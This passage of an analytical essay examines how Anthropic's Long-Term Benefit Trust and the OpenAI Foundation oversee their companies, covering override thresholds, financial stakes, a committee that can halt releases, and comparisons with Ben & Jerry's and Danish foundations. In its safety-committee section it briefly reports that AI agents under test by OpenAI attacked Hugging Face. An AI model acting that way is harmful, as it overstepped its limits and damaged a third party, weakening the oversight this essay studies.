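Neither description gave any numbers. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could change the Trust's rights either by a single vote of all the voting shares or by separate votes of three groups.

| Who had to approve | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
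|---|---|---|
| All voting shares together | 75% | 85% |
| *Or all three of these groups:* | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock (an early funding round) | A majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |

The charter excluded the Trust's own votes from these totals. It also required at least 75% of the directors to agree. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so when the Trust elected four of the seven, at least three of those four would have had to vote to weaken the Trust. The trustees could also have replaced a director who planned to vote that way, if they had found out in time.

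However, amending the charter may not be the only way to override the trustees. Stein-Perlman suspected that the 2023 descriptions referred to the unpublished trust agreement, not the charter. Fried and Reiter reviewed Anthropic's charters up to 2026 and still called the required majority "unspecified". If the agreement sets a lower threshold, shareholders might be able to install more agreeable trustees without amending the charter.

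Before the listing, investors also had a weaker check on the board. Fried and Reiter report that some decisions, specified in another unpublished agreement, could require the consent of either the preferred shareholders' director or at least 61% of the board. The Trust's four directors out of seven made up only 57%, so they could block a proposal on those matters but not pass one on their own.

### The founders' votes after the listing

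Press reports on the 2026 prospectus do not give a new threshold for the override or confirm that the old one still applies. The three-group route can't still apply as written, because NDTV Profit describes five classes of common stock and no preferred stock. Anthropic has evidently prepared for the possibility that the Trust's power will end. According to The Standard, the filing covers what would happen if the Class T stock no longer existed, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

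If the 85% threshold still applies, the result depends on whether the founders' special Class F share counts towards it. The reports don't settle this either, so what follows is inference.

If the Class F share counts, all the other shareholders together have only 49.9% of the votes, so they could not reach 85%, or even a simple majority, without the founders. The founders could not reach 85% alone either. They would need another 34.9 percentage points, about 70% of the votes attached to Class A shares, although some of these would come from their own Class A shares.

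If the Class F share doesn't count, the founders might still be able to block an override. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven owned slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, or about 13% between them. Partners such as Google and Amazon hold shares without general voting rights, so the founders have a larger percentage of the votes than of the company. If non-voting shares made up more than about a seventh of the total, the founders would have over 15% of the votes, enough to stop everyone else from reaching 85%.

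Outside investors probably can't remove Anthropic's trustees against the founders' wishes. A hedge fund that wanted to remove them over a long safety delay would have to persuade at least some of the people who run Anthropic, who may care more about safety than the fund does.

The trustees are in a weaker position if they disagree with the founders. In a dispute over a lucrative release, many investors would presumably side with the founders, and together they might have the votes to override the trustees. If the blogger thezvi is right that the prospectus lets the founders and employees overrule the Trust together, the founders would need only the support of their own staff, many of whom have a lot of money in the company. OpenAI's employees, who were in a similar position, reacted strongly in 2023 when the company's overseers threatened the value of their shares.

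### Stein-Perlman's doubts about the Trust

Before he obtained the charter, Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless. If the required majority was low, shareholders could take away the trustees' powers after any unpopular decision. Shareholders might never need to do so, because trustees who knew about the threat could avoid provoking them. He also thought the secrecy was a bad sign, because publishing a percentage would do Anthropic little harm and the company was therefore probably withholding the details because they would look weak.

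Stein-Perlman was also suspicious because the Trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce one until May 2024. The legal advisers had written that the company, and groups of stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough, could "enforce" the Trust. He worried that this gave the company and those stockholders another way to control the trustees.

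Anthropic answered part of the criticism in 2024 by saying that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they would not count towards any supermajority. The reassurance was important because both companies had invested heavily and might have wanted a say in a decision to stop selling a model. But Anthropic did not say who held the votes, a question Stein-Perlman considered crucial.

The charter reassured him only slightly. He found no serious problem in it, but noted that he was not a lawyer and might have missed one. He later softened his position. Somebody outside Anthropic told him that the enforcement clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this. He also tentatively came to think that the voting thresholds were reasonable.

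An 85% threshold is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Trust is powerless, since holders of just over 15% of the votes could save it. Stein-Perlman's complaint about the trust agreement holds up better. The public has to guess what threat, if any, the agreement poses to the trustees, who can read it and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

### The Ben & Jerry's board

Fried and Reiter think that overseers whom investors can't remove are the greater danger, and their main evidence is the dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company, it accepted a board of eleven and filled only two of the seats. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of their number.

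Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the company's finances and operations. Besides protecting the social mission, the independent directors could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open.

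Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Israeli law bars a company that sells in some places from refusing to sell in others. Fried and Reiter argue that the company could therefore leave the settlements only by leaving Israel.

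Ben & Jerry's announced in July 2021 that Zinger's licence would end the following year. The chief executive added a line to the announcement saying the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that the announcement didn't reflect their position.

At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund sold a $111 million holding. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, including the brand's Hebrew name.

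The directors sued Unilever twice. At the end of 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which changed the bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service. This disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

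### Why Fried and Reiter prefer the override

Fried and Reiter call disinterested overseers "self-appointed mission guardians". Companies install them because they believe that a business should partly serve society, that directors chosen by investors won't make it do so, and that independent people can represent society instead. But investors can't dismiss these guardians, and their pay doesn't encourage them to do the job well, because "benefiting humanity" is too open-ended a goal for a company to measure and reward.

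Other critics worry that these guardians will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but also warn of "double trouble", in which guardians both harm investors and defeat their own mission, as at Ben & Jerry's.

They argue that it also happened at OpenAI, where the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman nearly destroyed the company. Researchers known for caution eventually left to start competing companies, and OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

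Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's override, which they call a "kill switch", to make this less likely. Trustees who know that shareholders can remove them should avoid extreme decisions, and shareholders can act if they don't. They doubt that shareholders would use the override when humanity really was in danger, because most wouldn't want to and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention. They also think the Trust is less likely than the Foundation to clash with investors, because its purposes include shareholders' financial interests, while the Foundation's only goal is that advanced AI should benefit humanity.

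Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy Anthropic. They accept that the override also makes the trustees less able to protect the public. They don't claim to know whether OpenAI's arrangement is better or worse for society.

They doubt that OpenAI's current directors will repeat the events of 2023. But they think the danger grows over time, because nobody can predict who will hold these seats in twenty years. In 2000, nobody expected Ben & Jerry's directors to clash with Unilever over Israel.

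### What two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests. Investors could not remove the guardians at two of them, and both companies had a public crisis. Two cases are limited evidence against such boards, because even if half of them worked well in the long run, two chosen at random would both fail a quarter of the time. Boards like these also get little credit for their successes. The Waterbury factory stayed open with little public attention, while the dispute over Israel made headlines around the world.

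Some of the harm to Unilever had other causes. It published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, so the directors can't be responsible for the whole $10 billion fall. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive later left, but he had recently tried and failed to buy a business from the drug company GSK.

A dispute about where to sell ice cream is also a poor guide to a safety halt. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the directors exceeded their mandate, which covered the company's historical social mission and required it to be nonpartisan. If they are right, clearer limits on the directors' powers might have prevented the dispute without letting investors dismiss the directors. By contrast, stopping a dangerous model is an AI overseer's central job. A halt is also easier to undo than a public boycott, because the company can release the model once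 it passes its tests. But a mistaken halt at a company worth over a trillion dollars could cost far more than Unilever lost.

The outcome at Ben & Jerry's could suggest that the guardian directors had too little power. They failed because Unilever controlled enough of the business to hand it to Zinger. If Unilever had held an override, it could have dismissed them in 2021 and avoided much of the trouble, but the ice cream would still have been on sale in the settlements. That would have helped investors but done little for the directors' mission. Fried and Reiter's best answer is that directors who feared dismissal might have chosen a fight they could win.

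Fried and Reiter accept that harming investors isn't a failure in itself, since guardians exist partly to give up profits for a mission. But investors can use an override whenever they are unhappy enough, whether or not the mission has suffered. This matters most when people disagree about the danger. In the earlier worked example, shareholders who thought only about their shares would want to release the model unless the chance of an accident was above 5%, while the public would be better off waiting if it was above 0.2%. Trustees who insisted on waiting at 2% would be right, but those shareholders would consider them unreasonable.

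A high threshold reduces this problem, because a few shareholders who took the warning seriously could protect the trustees. An 85% override seems a sensible defence against trustees who have lost almost everyone's confidence. If the actual threshold in the trust agreement is much lower, Fried and Reiter's case for the override is considerably weaker.

### Attorneys general instead of investors

OpenAI's investors can remove some directors of the for-profit company, but not the Foundation's directors. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the for-profit board in any twelve months. When the structure took effect, Microsoft owned 27% of the company and the other outside holders owned 47%. If votes matched ownership, Microsoft had over a third of the outside votes, enough to block any such removal. The Foundation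 can also fill an empty seat immediately with its own choice, so Fried and Reiter think the investors' removal power has "little bite".

The attorneys general can apparently step in if the Foundation neglects its mission, for example by keeping directors who ignore it. They therefore push in the opposite direction from investors, who are more likely to object when an overseer is too cautious. They have already had some effect. In 2025, OpenAI talked with their offices and with civic leaders, then dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

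But approving a company's restructuring is very different from judging whether a model is safe. Having no financial stake in OpenAI doesn't give the attorneys general the time or expertise to read its safety tests. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the will, resources or political influence to supervise the Foundation effectively, and see little that anyone else could do if the attorneys general don't. Attorneys general are also elected politicians, who may hesitate to confront a large and popular employer.

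The Trust probably doesn't answer to them, because it is not a charity. As a purpose trust, it also has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting their duties, so somebody else needs the right to enforce it. Anthropic gave that right to itself and to long-standing shareholders. If the trustees did nothing about a dangerous but profitable model, the right to sue them would belong to the company that released it and to investors who stood to gain from the release.

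## How the OpenAI Foundation holds both control and a large stake

The OpenAI Foundation answers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can hold it to written terms. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted conditions. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware's are almost the same.

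Under these terms, the Foundation has to put its charitable mission first when safety is at issue, even though it also loses money when a safety decision costs OpenAI money.

### Control through Class N shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares, which are separate from its 26% stake. While the Foundation holds these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. Nobody else can make the Foundation give up its Class N shares. It could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board.

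OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell itself or its main assets, or to issue more Class N shares. With a few exceptions, it needs the same approval to create any other shares that can vote for directors, so investors can't gain control just by putting in more money.

Even so, the nonprofit controls less than it used to. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, explains that the nonprofit used to manage the business and that its mission came before profit in every decision. The mission now comes before profit only in decisions about safety and security.

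The Foundation could have ended up with much less. Under the plan that OpenAI dropped after talking to the attorneys general, the nonprofit would only have made grants for health care, education and science. Its stake would reportedly have been worth about $30 billion, less than a quarter of what it received.

### What the stake is worth now

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an updated percentage for the Foundation's stake or announced any sale of the Foundation's shares. But the company has issued new shares to investors, which reduces existing owners' percentages. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that if all this money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%.

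In November 2026, OpenAI received the first $11 billion of a round that could reach $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The last row of the table applies the campaign's method to this round. The calculation leaves out shares issued to employees. Including them would lower the percentage slightly.

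| Date | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's percentage | Value of its stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | About 22.3% | About $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | About 22% | About $275 billion |

A tax filing gives a lower figure of $167 billion for the Foundation's total assets, including its OpenAI stake. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026) cites a New York Times report for this. The filing probably covers the Foundation's assets in 2025, before the two funding rounds.

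These sums give the nonprofit much more to lose than before. In late 2023, it held a stake of about 2%, so a 5% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the nonprofit about $86 million. In November 2026, a 5% fall would have cost the Foundation nearly $14 billion.

Some critics think the Foundation should have received an even larger stake. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that fair compensation for the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the investors' caps would have been over half of the company. OpenAI replies that the Foundation also has a warrant. If Mowshowitz is right, a larger stake would have been fairer to the charity, but it would also have made a safety halt more expensive for the people who can order one.

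The Foundation's stake could also shrink for political reasons. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, describes a proposal to give the government 5% of the company, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't explained whose shares it would use. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner's percentage would shrink, and the Foundation's would fall from 22% to about 21%. If the shares all came from the Foundation, it would be left with about 17%, having given up over $60 billion in shares for a gift that benefited every other shareholder.

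### A warrant that depends on the price in 2040

The Foundation's warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It is still far from that, since the price new investors paid for shares has probably a little more than doubled since October 2025. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, complains that nobody can tell what OpenAI means by "significant" additional equity.

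In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would encourage the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution, which could bias decisions about releasing models. This would be a serious problem if the Foundation could collect as soon as the share price reached the target, but OpenAI explains that the payout depends on how far the price exceeds the target when the warrant expires. A six-month delay in 2026 would make little difference to the price in 2040 unless it allowed a competitor to take a lasting lead. The warrant therefore seems to reward OpenAI's eventual size more than its speed, though directors may see little difference between the two if they believe that the first company to build very powerful AI will win everything.

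### What the money pays for

The Foundation has given no deadline for spending the $25 billion it promised for health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it pledged to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

Its earlier grants were much smaller. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that a fund for community organizations gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits in 2025. The Foundation has since hired Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, to lead its work on diseases, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to lead its work on AI resilience.

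The Foundation's present plans don't depend much on OpenAI's share price. The whole $25 billion is about 9% of the stake's estimated value in November 2026, so the shares could lose nine-tenths of their value and still roughly cover it. A director therefore need not worry that a six-month safety delay would force the Foundation to cancel malaria or Alzheimer's grants it has already promised, though the delay could reduce what the Foundation might spend later.

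However, the Foundation can't pay researchers with shares in a private company. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*), so it is unlikely to pay dividends soon. To get much cash from its stake, the Foundation would have to sell shares or borrow against them. Selling will be easier after OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, which it hopes to do in 2027 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). The Foundation's directors will then have a reason to care about the share price in particular months, and a safety halt just before a planned sale would be especially unwelcome.

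The campaign Not For Private Gain considers the spending too slow. The $1 billion is less than 1% of the stake, while the law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would be $9.5 billion on a $190 billion stake. The campaign also suspects that some grants save OpenAI money. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appear to have paid for their membership from company funds.

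The resilience grants could create a more direct conflict. The Foundation might hesitate to fund researchers likely to find expensive faults in OpenAI's models, and might prefer to pay for courses that teach unemployed people to use ChatGPT. The campaign raised this possibility in 2025 but didn't claim that it had happened.

### The mission-only rule

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors follow the usual balancing rule for public benefit corporations (PBCs). The company's charter must contain a stricter rule for "safety and security issues". On these, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also binds members of the Foundation's Safety and Security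 Committee (SSC).

This is stronger than ordinary PBC law, which permits caution but doesn't require it. At OpenAI, a director who votes to hold back a dangerous model can tell investors who object that the charter forbade her to consider their financial interests.

The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule covers its financial interests as well as those of Microsoft and the employees. But when the new structure took effect, Taylor wrote that the mission "will be advanced through both the business and the Foundation". If the Foundation's grants are part of the mission, a director could argue that a $14 billion loss to the Foundation is a loss to humanity and so counts against a safety halt. An attorney general would probably reject this argument because it would make the rule almost meaningless, but a director who believed it wouldn't have to say so.

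OpenAI has removed safety from the mission statement in its filings. Fortune (2026) quotes a scholar, Ebrahim, who expects this to make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. That seems a little too pessimistic, since a model that causes a catastrophe doesn't benefit humanity. But a mission that mentions only benefits leaves directors free to decide that the medical advances from an early release outweigh a small chance of disaster.

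It is also unclear when the rule applies, because OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security issue. Withholding a model that could help terrorists surely qualifies, but cutting a safety team's budget might not, although it could affect many later releases. If directors treat a decision as commercial, they can consider shareholders' financial interests again. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company might make money by opposing safety laws.

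OpenAI's charter of principles, a public statement separate from the legal charter that contains the mission-only rule, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Keeping this promise could destroy much of the value of the Foundation's stake. OpenAI Group has to publish the principles and use them to carry out its mission, but the promise isn't in its legal charter. OpenAI hasn't explained whether directors would have to ignore shareholders' losses when deciding whether to keep it.

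### A committee that can stop a release

The SSC belongs to the Foundation, but OpenAI Group has agreed to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Managers therefore can't overrule the committee by pointing out that they followed company policy.

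Anthropic's trustees have no such power. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays.

The memorandum is less explicit about models that OpenAI hasn't released. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", and its approval right might let it stop a dangerous training run or an internal test. But the memorandum only mentions halting a release. The difference became important in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A document from September 2024 sets out the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI hasn't published it. The Foundation has to tell California's attorney general before it materially changes those powers, but it doesn't need his permission.

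Kolter must sit on the Foundation's board and not on OpenAI Group's, so he owes no duty to OpenAI Group's shareholders. He can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other information they see about AI safety. This access partly fixes the lack of information on the old board, whose members learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

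Other members of the committee can also sit on the company's board. According to OpenAI, they included Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman when Kolter joined in 2024. All three now sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. If they are still on the committee, they outnumber Kolter and the one other member known to serve only the Foundation.

### Nine people on both boards

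In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board. It promised that within a year it would have a second director who served only the Foundation. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is a non-voting observer at the company.

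Christiano led safety research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He confirmed in replies to Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, that he has no equity in the company. He wrote there that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He roughly estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Someone with these views seems unlikely to approve releases just to please investors.

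But his appointment changed the overlap between the boards less than OpenAI's earlier plan would have. The memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director who would serve only on that board, and OpenAI originally said that one of its directors would "transition" to this role. That would have left six of the eight directors on both boards. Instead, OpenAI kept all seven shared directors, added two bank executives to both boards in July 2026, and then appointed Christiano. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also oversee the company. In the *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, campaigners accept that the appointment met the requirement but call it "the bare minimum".

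The overlap weakens the Foundation's most important general power. If its board decides by simple majority, removing a director of the company takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need four votes from people who also sit on the company's board and have presumably taken part in the decisions they would be judging. Several of these people also run businesses that deal with OpenAI.

OpenAI defends the arrangement as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Two boards with different members might give managers contradictory instructions, or waste months arguing about which had the final say. Directors who attend the company's meetings also understand its business better than outsiders do. But Kolter and Christiano can attend as observers, so the Foundation could have well-informed directors without giving them a second set of duties. Separate boards might still disagree, but some disagreement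 is to be expected if the Foundation is supposed to restrain the company.

Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on how their duties on each board differ. The company's chief compliance officer helps teach it, which is slightly odd because the training covers when to put the mission before the company.

### Campaigners' verdict after a year

Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 terms of the California agreement in September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment. It rated OpenAI compliant with five, including the terms on the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the SSC's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance with another eight because it had no evidence of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the independence of the company's directors, and the company's duty to give the Foundation the staff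 and resources it needs.

The case on the mission-only rule rests mainly on the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that OpenAI missed beforehand. These may show that OpenAI was careless, but that doesn't prove its directors considered shareholders' profits. The directors might have followed the rule and still failed to understand the danger, or never heard about it.

The complaint about staff is more convincing. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign of anyone employed to help them oversee the company. The Foundation's first full-time hires, announced in March 2026, mostly work on grants and general operations. Lack of money or legal power can't explain this. OpenAI Group must provide reasonable help free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about what the Foundation needs.

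Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a possible explanation at the Musk trial. He testified that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have been describing the nonprofit's oversight role. But if the Foundation's leaders do mainly think of it as a grantmaker, its stake has influenced it in a way the mission-only rule can't prevent. The Foundation would become good at giving away money and never build the staff to question OpenAI's safety tests, even if nobody traded safety for money in any particular decision.

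OpenAI calls its structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it said he had been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. He brings expertise the committee needed, but one more part-time member is a small addition to the oversight of a company with thousands of employees.

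### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting its mission, and California can also go to court to enforce the memorandum. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The Foundation has to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study these proposals at the Foundation's expense.

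The attorney general gets three weeks' notice but no veto, and might have to persuade a court to intervene if he objected. The notice requirement doesn't cover new models, so OpenAI could release one before his office had heard anything about the safety tests, unless somebody mentioned them at a quarterly meeting.

Fried and Reiter doubted that the attorneys general would have the will to supervise the Foundation. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, which is some evidence of that will. But investigating an accident is easier than judging a model beforehand, when the danger is uncertain and the company is promising large benefits.

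### Can a rule cancel out a stake?

The mission-only rule should help when a director already believes that a release is dangerous. In the earlier example, an overseer who ignored the company's money would delay a release whenever the chance of a preventable accident was above 0.2%. If she thought the chance was 1% and voted for release to protect the Foundation's shares, she would break the rule.

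The rule does much less to prevent bias in how she arrives at 1%. If the test results are ambiguous, the hope of funding medical research could bias her estimate just as owning shares herself could. She might then approve the release without consciously considering money.

It would also be hard to catch a director who broke the rule deliberately. A director who approved a model for financial reasons is unlikely to say so in the minutes. Investors have little reason to sue OpenAI Group's directors for giving investors' interests too much weight. The Foundation could sue, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board and would have to vote to sue the board they belong to.

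In 2025, Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general should require the SSC to record its reasons for each important decision at the time. A written estimate of the danger would be especially useful, because outsiders could later compare it with the test results and with estimates from people with no connection to OpenAI. Directors who expected that comparison would still be tempted to be optimistic, but they would have to be more careful about giving in to the temptation.

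### Selling the shares or dividing the Foundation

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, so it could sell its ordinary shares and remove most of its conflict of interest without losing control. If it reduced its stake from 22% to 5%, it would lose about $3 billion instead of $14 billion when OpenAI's value fell by 5%. Selling would also make its charitable work safer, because a foundation with nearly all its wealth in one company could lose most of it in a single accident, just when it might need the money to help the victims.

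The Foundation would need a long time to sell its stake. OpenAI originally hoped to raise at least $30 billion in its latest round and had to settle for a target of $15 billion to $20 billion. The Foundation's shares are worth over ten times that, and a large sale could frighten investors and push down the price. Insider trading law would be another obstacle, since the Foundation's committee might know about a dangerous model before the public did. The Foundation could set a schedule of sales in advance, but until the sales were over, its directors would have a stronger reason than before to want a high share price soon.

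The public would also lose out if the Foundation sold its shares early and OpenAI then became vastly more valuable, because the Foundation would have much less to spend than if it had kept them. OpenAI promised for years that its success would pay for benefits to everyone, and the shares are now the main way it can keep that promise. Unless the Foundation also sold or cancelled its warrant, it would still have the warrant, which encourages risk more than ordinary shares do.

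It might be better to divide the Foundation in two. One charity would own the ordinary shares and the warrant, make the grants, and could keep everything it gained from OpenAI's success. A second charity, with its own directors and staff, would hold the Class N shares and run the SSC. It would have no financial stake, much like Anthropic's Trust. The Foundation's board could propose this itself, though it would probably have to notify the attorneys general and might need to renegotiate its agreements with them.

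The second charity would need a reliable income, because an overseer that had to ask OpenAI for money each year would soon depend on it again. An endowment of $1 billion, less than half a percent of what the Foundation owns, would provide $50 million a year for researchers and lawyers if spent at 5% a year. The charity might also need a new legal right to sue OpenAI Group's directors, because its Class N shares alone might not meet the threshold in PBC law.

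A smaller reform would be to fill the SSC entirely with people who sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and who have no part in the Foundation's grants. They would still know that a halt would leave the Foundation poorer, but they wouldn't be deciding how to spend its money or have to explain a fall in the share price to the company's board.

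## What other foundation-owned companies show

Nonprofits that control a company and own a large part of it are common in Northern Europe, particularly in Denmark. Nonprofits of this kind control the brewer Carlsberg, the watchmaker Rolex and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Their record gives some idea of how an overseer behaves when its charitable work depends on the company's success.

### How an industrial foundation works

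Researchers call such an owner an industrial foundation. Typically, a founder permanently gives his company's shares to a nonprofit, sometimes in his will. The foundation spends some of the company's dividends on charity. According to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*, Danish industrial foundations gave away DKK 18.1 billion (about $2.6 billion) in 2023, more than half of it for research and innovation.

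Nobody owns the foundation, so no shareholder can demand its profits or dismiss its board. Its directors usually choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, and often include members of the founder's family. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises these foundations.

An industrial foundation has less freedom to sell its shares than an ordinary investor. Its charter usually makes owning the company its main objective, and Danish law requires it to preserve its capital. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, explains that these foundations combine business with philanthropy but give priority to the business. The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to put its charitable mission ahead of the business when safety is at issue.

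Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), divide nonprofit owners into two types. Some, like the owners of Novo Nordisk and Rolex, control a company mainly to earn money for charity, and run it for profit much as its competitors do. Others control a company so that the business itself serves a social purpose, such as employing disadvantaged workers. Eldar and Ørberg put OpenAI in the second group before its 2025 restructuring, which they say seems to move it towards the first. If they are right, Danish foundations are a better guide to the OpenAI Foundation than to the board that dismissed Sam Altman. But the Foundation still has a committee that can halt releases, so it doesn't fully fit either group.

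### Studies of Danish companies

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) tracks 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with about 50,000 other Danish companies, and separately with family-owned ones. The foundation-owned companies were much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, so the researchers adjusted for size, profitability and industry.

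| Foundation-owned companies | Compared with all others | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|
| Assets paid for with owners' money instead of debt | 11 percentage points more | 6 points more |
| Managers leaving, per 100 companies, after a year without a loss | 7 fewer | 3 fewer |
| Managers leaving, per 100 companies, after a loss | About 2 more | About 7 more |
| Closures and takeovers | Fewer | No clear difference |

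Low debt makes a company less likely to fail in a bad year, so these owners seem financially cautious. They were also patient with managers until the company lost money. After a loss, more managers left foundation-owned companies, perhaps because it is easier for a foundation to replace a manager than for a family to replace a relative. Among large companies, however, the extra departures after a loss were not statistically clear.

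Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. This comparison favors foundation-owned companies because founders often create the foundation about 30 years after the company, so businesses that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached age 30. Among these, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80% of the others.

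Even this doesn't prove that foundation ownership made the companies last. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that founders may choose a foundation because their company already suits long-term ownership. A founder with a stable business and little debt has more reason to set up a foundation than one who expects to need new investors every year.

Foundation-owned companies differed from other companies less in their investment than in their finances. Thomsen and colleagues scored companies' long-term behaviour on an index from 0 to 1 covering investment, employment and financing. Foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and the others 0.46. Among large companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on the investment part of the index. Foundation owners may be better at keeping a company solvent than at making it invest more for the long term.

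Evidence on profits is mixed. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* summarises a talk in which Thomsen presented data on 318 listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies were more profitable than family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that foundation-owned firms performed somewhat worse financially than matching family firms and took the same cautious approach to borrowing.

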